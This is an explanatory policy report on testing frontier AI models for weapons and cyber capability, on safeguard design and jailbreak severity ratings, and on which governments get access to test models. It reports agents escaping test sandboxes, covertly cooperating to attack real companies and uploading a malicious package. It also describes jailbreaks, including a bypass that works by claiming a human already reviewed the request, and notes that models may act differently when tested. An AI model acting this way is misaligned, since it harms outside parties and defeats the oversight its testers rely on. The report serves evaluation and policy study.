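OpenAI has also begun to test skills that matter more to experienced researchers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model has to invent new methods in computational biology, and a third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. A model that did well on all three might help a working scientist choose what to try next, which the older exams barely measure. OpenAI calls the tests exploratory, and none compares scientists' work with and without the model.

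### Whether the tests measure real risk

Some critics think the tests exaggerate the danger. Their best evidence is the laboratory trial, in which models that beat experts on exams made little clear difference to how well novices performed. Anthropic partly agrees. It gives less weight to impressive results from short tests because AI often does worse in real work, and it cannot check whether the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced would function.

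A null result with beginners is weak evidence of what experienced users could do with a later model, because people and models both improve. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and novices with four hours of training in how to use them. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone, which suggests that a practised user could get more from the same model.

Other critics worry that tests underestimate what models can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines a task in which models and people analyse and design genetic sequences. It roughly estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost. A larger computing budget might have raised the model's score. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

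Both groups can object that each judgement rests on little evidence. The same review points out that Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 relies heavily on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. The reviewers still agree that the model is probably below the threshold, but they consider this level of testing too shallow for more powerful models.

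*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* faults developers, including Anthropic, for relying on experts' judgement without control groups, random assignment or statistical thresholds set in advance. It proposes that testers define beforehand who the user is, how much harm the scenario involves and how often users must succeed. The criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic's latest work. The trial of Mythos Preview had a control group and a numerical threshold for a notable result, but several later exercises had no control group.

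An internet-only control group also leaves out the other AI models a government could use if a developer refused it access. The Mythos Preview trial is unusually useful here because it included a group using Opus 4.6, which shows how much more the new model helped than an older one. A group using the best downloadable model would be even more useful.

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, doubt that anyone can put an exact number on AI's contribution to weapons risks, but still want governments to study ways of evaluating it. That seems right for uplift trials. A developer can learn from them that one model helps more than another, or that plans still contain errors that would make them fail, without being able to calculate the probability of an attack.

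### What the trials leave unknown about state programs

As of mid-2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested experts. The planning trials come closer, but their participants worked alone or in small teams for a few days at most, while a state program may employ hundreds of people for years.

The laboratory trial is least reassuring about state programs, because their staff may already have the skills that most of the novices lacked. A state program would use a model mainly for analysis and planning, where novices gained the most. But its trained staff would start from a much higher baseline than Zhang and colleagues' participants, so their accuracy is unlikely to rise fourfold.

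Limited evidence suggests that experts can gain more than beginners from a model's help, since they are better at asking precise questions and catching mistakes. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic also found in the chemical tests of Mythos 5 that the model gave more help to people with more scientific expertise.

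Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in fields the user knew little about. One of them cautioned that people may just not notice errors outside their own field. Both observations could apply to a state program, where a virologist could use the model to learn some engineering and then ask an engineer to check the answer. Participants in most of the trials had no colleague from another field to check the model's answers.

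A weapons program can also run an experiment, give the results to the model and try again. Anthropic tested a harmless version of this by showing models eight earlier attempts at a sequence-design task, with their scores. Mythos 5 improved on most measures, especially in predicting which sequences would perform best. A single 16-hour planning session cannot measure how much a model might help over months of such cycles.

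Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams, which is the published finding closest to a state weapons program. That judgement rests on ratings and small exercises, and Anthropic does not estimate how much time a program would save. Since November, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5's successor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A government laboratory might fit that description, and it would have the trained staff and equipment that most trial participants lacked.

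Anthropic also thinks a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. In June, Anthropic did not believe such states were prioritizing this.

### Nuclear testing behind closed doors

There is much less public evidence on nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a partnership that began in February 2024. Anthropic has said it does not publish the results. All the weapons-related tests in its system card for Mythos 5 concern chemical or biological weapons.

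One public product of the partnership is a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced it in August 2025, having developed it with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, but that figure does not measure how much the AI model could help with a weapon.

OpenAI has published some tests of its models' nuclear knowledge. For models released in early 2025, it used only unclassified information and acknowledged that a fuller assessment would need more work with the Energy Department. A model could do well on such a test by repeating textbook physics, and the testers could not compare its answers with the classified knowledge a weapons designer would need.

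Under American law, most information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. A foreign program could learn which problems matter from a detailed list of test questions. Graders need a security clearance to know whether a model's answer is right, and publishing their grades could confirm that a model guessed correctly. The public therefore does not know what the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) asked, how the models scored, what baseline it compared them with or how much uplift it found.

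Evidence of how much a model would help state weapons programs would be most useful to a developer. The US National Nuclear Security Administration employs or funds people with weapons experience and could in principle compare their work with and without a model, but whether it has done so is not public.

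## Testing cyber capability and the safeguards around it

A model's cyber capability is easier to test than its ability to help with weapons. A tester can build a practice network, tell the model to attack it and see whether it gets in, and publishing the score reveals no state secrets. UK AISI published several such results in 2026. In April, the best model took over a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. By December, a newer model had broken into a much better protected network in all twelve attempts.

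Those scores are harder to interpret when deciding about access, because a government may have good reasons to want exactly the ability the tests measure.

### Why cyber differs from weapons of mass destruction

No treaty bans cyber weapons, although treaties do ban biological and chemical ones. The United States and Britain acknowledge that their cyber units, Cyber Command and the National Cyber Force, carry out offensive operations. UN member states have endorsed voluntary norms against damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but international law does not clearly prohibit spying through computers. A developer therefore has to decide for itself whether to help a foreign cyber unit, within the limits of export law.

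Defenders also need most of the skills that attackers need, and they often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to repair it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, therefore tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risks. Almost every model worth giving to a defender would cross a threshold based only on whether a model helps attackers.

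Governments disagree internally about what to do with a flaw. Anthropic cites the US government's position that disclosing a new flaw responsibly is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". In some cases, though, an agency keeps the flaw for its own use, and American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep.

### Practice networks and scores

One of the two main kinds of test used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. But each task tests only one skill, while a real intrusion may need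 dozens of steps in the right order.

A cyber range tests the whole sequence of an attack on a simulated network. UK AISI's first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from looking around a company network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. In both, the model starts with access to the network. Zero Energy, which UK AISI built later in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

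| Model | Published | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | Cooling Tower | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
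| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

These samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the newer version's better score on The Last Ones could be luck. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, although the early version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that test, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would have handled industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that both versions had the same name. A government or developer that relies on a test of "Mythos Preview" therefore needs to know which version the testers used.

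GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve of its runs. Luck can't plausibly explain this, since even allowing for the small sample, the result implies a true success rate of at least about 74%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven runs before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes that Zero Energy's designers had not intended.

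In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. If other runs cost about the same, a cyber unit could try to hack a thousand networks for $50,000. No state employs enough excellent hackers to work on that many networks at once, so the model could be useful even to a state that would gain little from hiring one more.

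Zero Energy is still easier than a well-run real network. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. On the earlier ranges, too, models were not penalised for setting off alarms. An attacker who sets off many alarms may do very well on a range but get caught within minutes at a bank. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously. It advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

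### Where Mythos 5 stands

UK AISI has not published a Zero Energy score for any Anthropic model, though it expects to test other companies' models. Anyone comparing Mythos 5 with GPT-6.2 Astra must therefore rely on other evidence. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts, but that was three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

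Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. It also reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of these benchmarks. GPT-5.5 did as well as the early Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which partly supports the sceptics, but the newer version then surpassed GPT-5.5 by solving Cooling Tower.

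The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has published scores for Chinese models but apparently none for Mythos. Its scale combines results from many tasks, and a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Such a gain would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to about 91%, and a 10% chance to about 53%.

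CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model at its release, which made it a useful baseline. CAISI based its cyber score for the later Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about developing exploits (working methods of using a flaw to break in), so it gave the score a wider margin of error. That benchmark would not show whether a model that is good at writing exploits is poor at finding its way through a network.

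### How quickly a result goes out of date

UK AISI also estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over a year, the earlier rate gives a little under a threefold increase and the later rate almost sixfold. At the later rate, task length would grow by more than half in the three months that ENISA waited for Mythos 5.

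The institute can no longer measure the best models this way. It gave each model a small computing budget so it could compare results over time, but Mythos Preview still completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A test that a model always passes shows only the minimum level of its ability. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field and quotes Stanford's AI Index, which found that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months".

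Most of the institute's time estimates are also experts' guesses, because it timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks. Capability is clearly rising, but the doubling time is too uncertain to predict exactly what a model will be able to do next spring.

### Judging safeguards separately from capability

UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests to measure what the models can do. That is close to what a government with relaxed safeguards, or someone who stole the weights, would get. A member of the public who asked the released version for the same help would run into refusals and classifiers. To judge the released version, testers have to attack those safeguards and see what it takes to get past them.

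One way to score safeguards is by how much it costs to break them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while the other two could be jailbroken cheaply. But a good result can't rule out a method the testers didn't try. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

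A model could also score perfectly on such a test by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Getting answers to harmless requests matters a great deal to a defensive agency.

### Anthropic's layers and the safety margin

Anthropic protects Fable 5 with several layers of safeguards and assumes that each will sometimes fail. An attacker has to bypass both the model's training and the classifiers to get an answer. Anthropic also searches for patterns of misuse afterward, and an attacker caught this way loses the account.

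Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups for the classifiers:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water system, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include breaking into a client's network to test it, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Security professionals do this work legitimately, but Anthropic blocks it on Fable 5 until it can better restrict it to "known good actors".
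- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of these, but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates. When the classifiers block these, they have usually made a mistake.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the blocked requests in the third and fourth groups a "safety margin". A classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

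When harmful requests are rare, nearly all the requests a classifier blocks are usually harmless. In an invented example, 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, a classifier might block 8 of them and 100 harmless requests. Widening the margin might stop one more harmful request but raise the number of harmless requests blocked to 1,000. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model and accepted that users would find it frustrating.

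The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who fools the classifier slightly may only get an answer to a question that was harmless anyway. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, gives the example of an early universal jailbreak of ChatGPT that worked on almost any request.

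Once other companies' models can find a certain kind of software flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable find it too, so that defenders can repair it. A classifier may struggle to apply this rule, because a request to check some code can look the same whether the flaw in it is obvious or very hard to find.

### Four criteria for rating a bypass

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgent it is, and a government may have to decide whether to intervene. AI Frontiers criticizes developers for disputing the severity of reported jailbreaks and setting their own deadlines for fixing them. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

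| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on one narrow target | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Requires specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known online |

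An early draft in July turned these into a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up the four scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. They may raise the result if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and they don't score the other factors.

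Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even if the model behaved identically, because the baseline has changed and every scanner now detects the flaw.

The last two criteria fit criminals better than states. Difficulty and obscurity lower a method's score, but they hardly slow an intelligence service, which can employ skilled jailbreakers and wait months for them to succeed. Discoverability can also change overnight if someone posts the method online.

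In November the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) says the system rates them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the Forum's system is probably a later stage of the same work. No government or regulator is known to have adopted either version.

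### The retest after the Amazon report

The first prominent test case came before the criteria existed. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US export order of 12 June followed.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration, even the small and cheap Haiku 4.5. The capability gain, which is the first criterion, was therefore close to zero. If assessors scored it at exactly zero, the finding would be rated CJS-0, no matter how widely the method worked or how easy it was to use.

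This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the method, because Amazon's researchers might have got more out of Fable 5 with harder targets. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and reached only into the safety margin, though it proposed the scale after losing weeks of business because of the finding.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this method, not to jailbreaks in general. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred blocked requests in a row should attract attention. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

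The new classifier is an improvement, but it interrupts people doing routine programming more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

### What this leaves open for a government that wants fewer safeguards

Most of this work concerns people who get around Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak scale doesn't apply to a government that receives Mythos without the cyber safeguards, and CAISI's praise for the classifiers shouldn't reassure that government's neighbours. The relevant evidence is the capability tests, which measure a model working alone. They do not show how much more a trained cyber unit could do with the model than with its existing tools and the best model it can download.

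Measuring how much a model helps a government's cyber unit would take a controlled trial like those in biology, but with professional hackers. Results from a practice network would still be weak evidence of how the unit would perform against a rival's defenders, who may have a frontier model too.

In Anthropic's grouping of requests, a high-risk dual use is legitimate work or an attack depending on who does it and "under what authorization". That authorisation is harder to judge for governments. A company that tests a bank's network has the bank's permission, but a military cyber unit has only its own government's permission and not the target's, so whether it is authorised depends on whose law one applies. Control over "known good actors" would verify that officials really work for the government they claim to represent, but it would not settle whether they are authorised.

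A government might ask for some abilities and not others. For example, a power company's regulator could need help testing industrial control systems but have no use for ransomware. Anthropic's four groups show that it can describe such distinctions in detail, but it has not published a version for state customers or said which prohibited uses would stay blocked for a government with access to Mythos.

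### Models that broke into real systems during tests

All the tests so far treat the user as the source of danger. Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that models had broken into real companies during tests of the models' hacking ability. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. In July, OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Members of Congress demanded urgent action.

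Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, including the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real and discounted it. Anthropic called this behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

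The testers are partly to blame, since the models were following instructions and someone else had left the connection open. But a careful human hacker who noticed that a practice target looked like a real company would stop and ask, and these models carried on. The incidents show that this can happen, but we don't know how often because the developers have not said how many tests ran without trouble.

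Classifiers that look for malicious users are little help here because the testers had a legitimate purpose, so containment matters more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, begins with sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment) during research and adds close monitoring when staff use models internally.

A government agency that tested Mythos on a copy of its own power grid would need the same precautions. If the copy had a forgotten connection to a neighbouring country's network, the neighbour's investigators might trace an intrusion to a government computer and would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

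## Who runs the tests and whether other governments can rely on them

Developers run most of the tests on frontier models, and a foreign government usually sees only the results they publish. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain check some of this work, but neither can force a developer to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked two companies to temporarily withhold their new models from UK AISI, and Anthropic appears to have complied.

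### Developers and the evaluators they invite

A developer can test a model earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else. Its staff can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and examine its internals months before release, but they work for a company that wants to sell it. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio have less reason to be lenient, although the developer decides which version they get and how long they can test it.

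On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump in which they promised outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check again. A board committee then receives all the reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

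These reports go to the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to show them to any government. An auditor could also find that every control works as intended without measuring how much the model would help a foreign cyber unit.

### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). The other two are with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concludes that every major American laboratory now takes part, but Meta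 was not among the five.

By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total does not show how thorough each evaluation was. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

SecureWorld reports that testing with Anthropic exposed ways around Anthropic's safeguards, such as claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

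A foreign government still has reasons to be careful with CAISI's conclusions. The centre has no permanent legal standing. White House officials forced out its previous director, Collin Burns, after four days over Burns's ties to Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time. CAISI also has a strategic purpose, since NIST expects the agreements to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Without a published score for Mythos, outsiders can't examine CAISI's judgement of the model that many governments most want.

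UK AISI publishes more about American models. Britain set it up in 2023, and it has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. After it tested Mythos in April, many other countries wanted to learn from its work, the responsible British minister told reporters (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). UK AISI offered them a source of evidence independent of both the developer and the developer's home government.

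### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of some models before other organisations get them. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out the process:

- Officials develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capability, with a threshold.
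- The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
- The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before a model's release, which readers could easily take to mean public release. In the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may happen much earlier than public release. A foreign testing institute on the list of partners would therefore still get access after the US government.

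The order rules out using this process as a mandatory licence, but the Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The US export-control order that came ten days later gives some support to that criticism, because it showed developers that the government could cut off their foreign customers by other means. A company thinking of declining a review would have had that in mind.

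Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold, so a model that was unusually helpful with dangerous pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also takes a hands-off approach to open models, and quotes an industry adviser saying that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework would therefore provide no evidence about the models that a government could download if a developer refused it access.

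Foreign governments may also be uneasy about the NSA judging how dangerous a model is. The agency reportedly uses Mythos in operations against adversaries, so it may want to use the same model against some of the governments asking for it.

No criteria appear to have been published since. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework in August, but Fortune (2026) reported that officials had no plan to publish it, so the public did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it set or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner.

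A fair argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry American officials. This argument is much weaker for the framework, which the order does not classify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The Federation is concerned with American interests, but a foreign government has even less reason for such faith.

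### The White House request about UK AISI

For years, UK AISI had tested American models before release, but in September it did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on 22 September.

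A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". UK AISI had tested earlier models before release, so either the policy was new or American testers had previously finished in time.

The stated reason is that American defenders should get to repair their systems first. It does not suggest that UK AISI was careless or likely to leak anything. But Britain could make the same argument for itself, since its hospitals and banks run much of the same software. Giving American defenders a head start delays British ones by a few weeks, which could be harmful if attackers got hold of a similar model in the meantime.

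On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The evidence for the reversal is therefore one newspaper's report. UK AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with that report but don't confirm it, because the institute published them in December, after OpenAI had released the model in November.

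Accounts of the dispute describe a request and mention no legal order. A request was probably enough because the developers need their home government's goodwill for contracts and export permission, while UK AISI has no power to insist. A state could therefore deprive a close ally of evidence without interfering with the ally's testers.

A British minister deciding in late September how urgently hospitals should prepare for Mythos 5.1 would have had Anthropic's own report and whatever American officials chose to pass on. Nothing suggests that the United States slanted its account, but Britain would have found it hard to tell if it had. A country that supplies AI models could publicise tests that make a model look safe to buy and withhold tests that show it would be useful as a weapon.

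The European Commission has stronger formal powers, because since August it has been able to demand a model for evaluation. No developer is known to have faced such a demand while its own government was asking it to refuse. A US developer in that position would have to choose between a large European fine and a dispute with the US government, and the Commission can't be sure which it would choose.

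### What allied governments have agreed to share

A month before the dispute, the United States and Britain had both endorsed early access. They belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The five countries' interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models". It gives no number of days, so the White House could have argued that a short wait was still timely.

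The ministers also discussed "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny", but the communiqué does not list any. The five governments may have agreed on some in private, but developers and other governments can't apply criteria they haven't seen. The ministers shared lessons from exercises in which officials rehearsed responding to an AI crisis, but they did not promise to give one another models or test results.

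Britain and Canada went into more detail on 13 October, when they renewed an agreement from 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), their institutes will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do, what new risks are emerging and how to test for them. Sensitive reports can be sent through Five Eyes channels. The two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

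Canadian officials could therefore learn how UK AISI designed a test and what it concluded, without having a model to run the test on. They would also miss whatever UK AISI missed. If UK AISI couldn't get a new model, it would have no findings about that model to share with them.

Australia signed a similar memorandum with Britain in May, before its own institute was fully set up. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing information on risks and good testing practice. A wider network of institutes, including those of Britain, the United States and the EU, has agreed on principles such as making evaluations reproducible. But MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that in February the network's members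 were still discussing what information to share. One institute can't reproduce another's result without knowing the exact model version tested, the safeguards in place and the computing budget, even if both accept the principle.

### Three ways to get evidence about a foreign model

A government can rely on the supplier state's result, test the model together with the supplier, or test it alone.

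Relying on the supplier is cheapest, and a country with no testing institute may have no alternative. It has to trust the supplier's honesty, skill and choice of questions. The American benchmark measures hacking because American officials worry about attacks on American networks. A foreign health ministry might care more about whether the model makes mistakes in the local language or how easily an outsider could trick it into revealing patient records, and even an honest American result would not settle either point.

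Governments need less trust in each other when they test a model jointly. In late 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes contributed experts and tests, so each could see where the other's results differed from its own. This suits allies better than rivals, because two hostile governments would probably not share their best tests for weapons capabilities. Joint testing also lasts only as long as both sides want it, as Britain found out less than two years later.

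A government that tests a model alone needs to trust only its own staff, but it also needs access to the model. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download their weights. It ran three of them on its own servers, without asking DeepSeek or the Chinese government for permission, and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

CAISI reported in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) that the best American models outperformed DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about twelve times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their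 work.

These measurements are useful, and because the weights are public, a sceptical government can repeat many of the tests. The presentation was less neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but had no equivalent test for official American positions. A third country could reasonably accept the jailbreak figures and ignore the slogan. CAISI tested the bare models, so its figures do not show how DeepSeek's own servers filter requests or handle customers' data.

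Nobody can do the same with Mythos unless Anthropic agrees. A recipient that wanted to test it properly would need the version with relaxed safeguards, which the developer is hesitating to hand over. The developer could give a small testing team access before the whole agency, which limits the danger if the testers and the eventual users are separate. The results would help the recipient decide whether to use the model, but they would do little to reassure a neighbouring government, which would have to trust a rival's report on the rival's own new tool.

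### Why a good result may mislead

Reassuring results are weaker evidence than alarming ones, whoever runs the test. A model that breaks into a practice network has proved that it can, but a model that fails may have the ability without the testers having elicited it.

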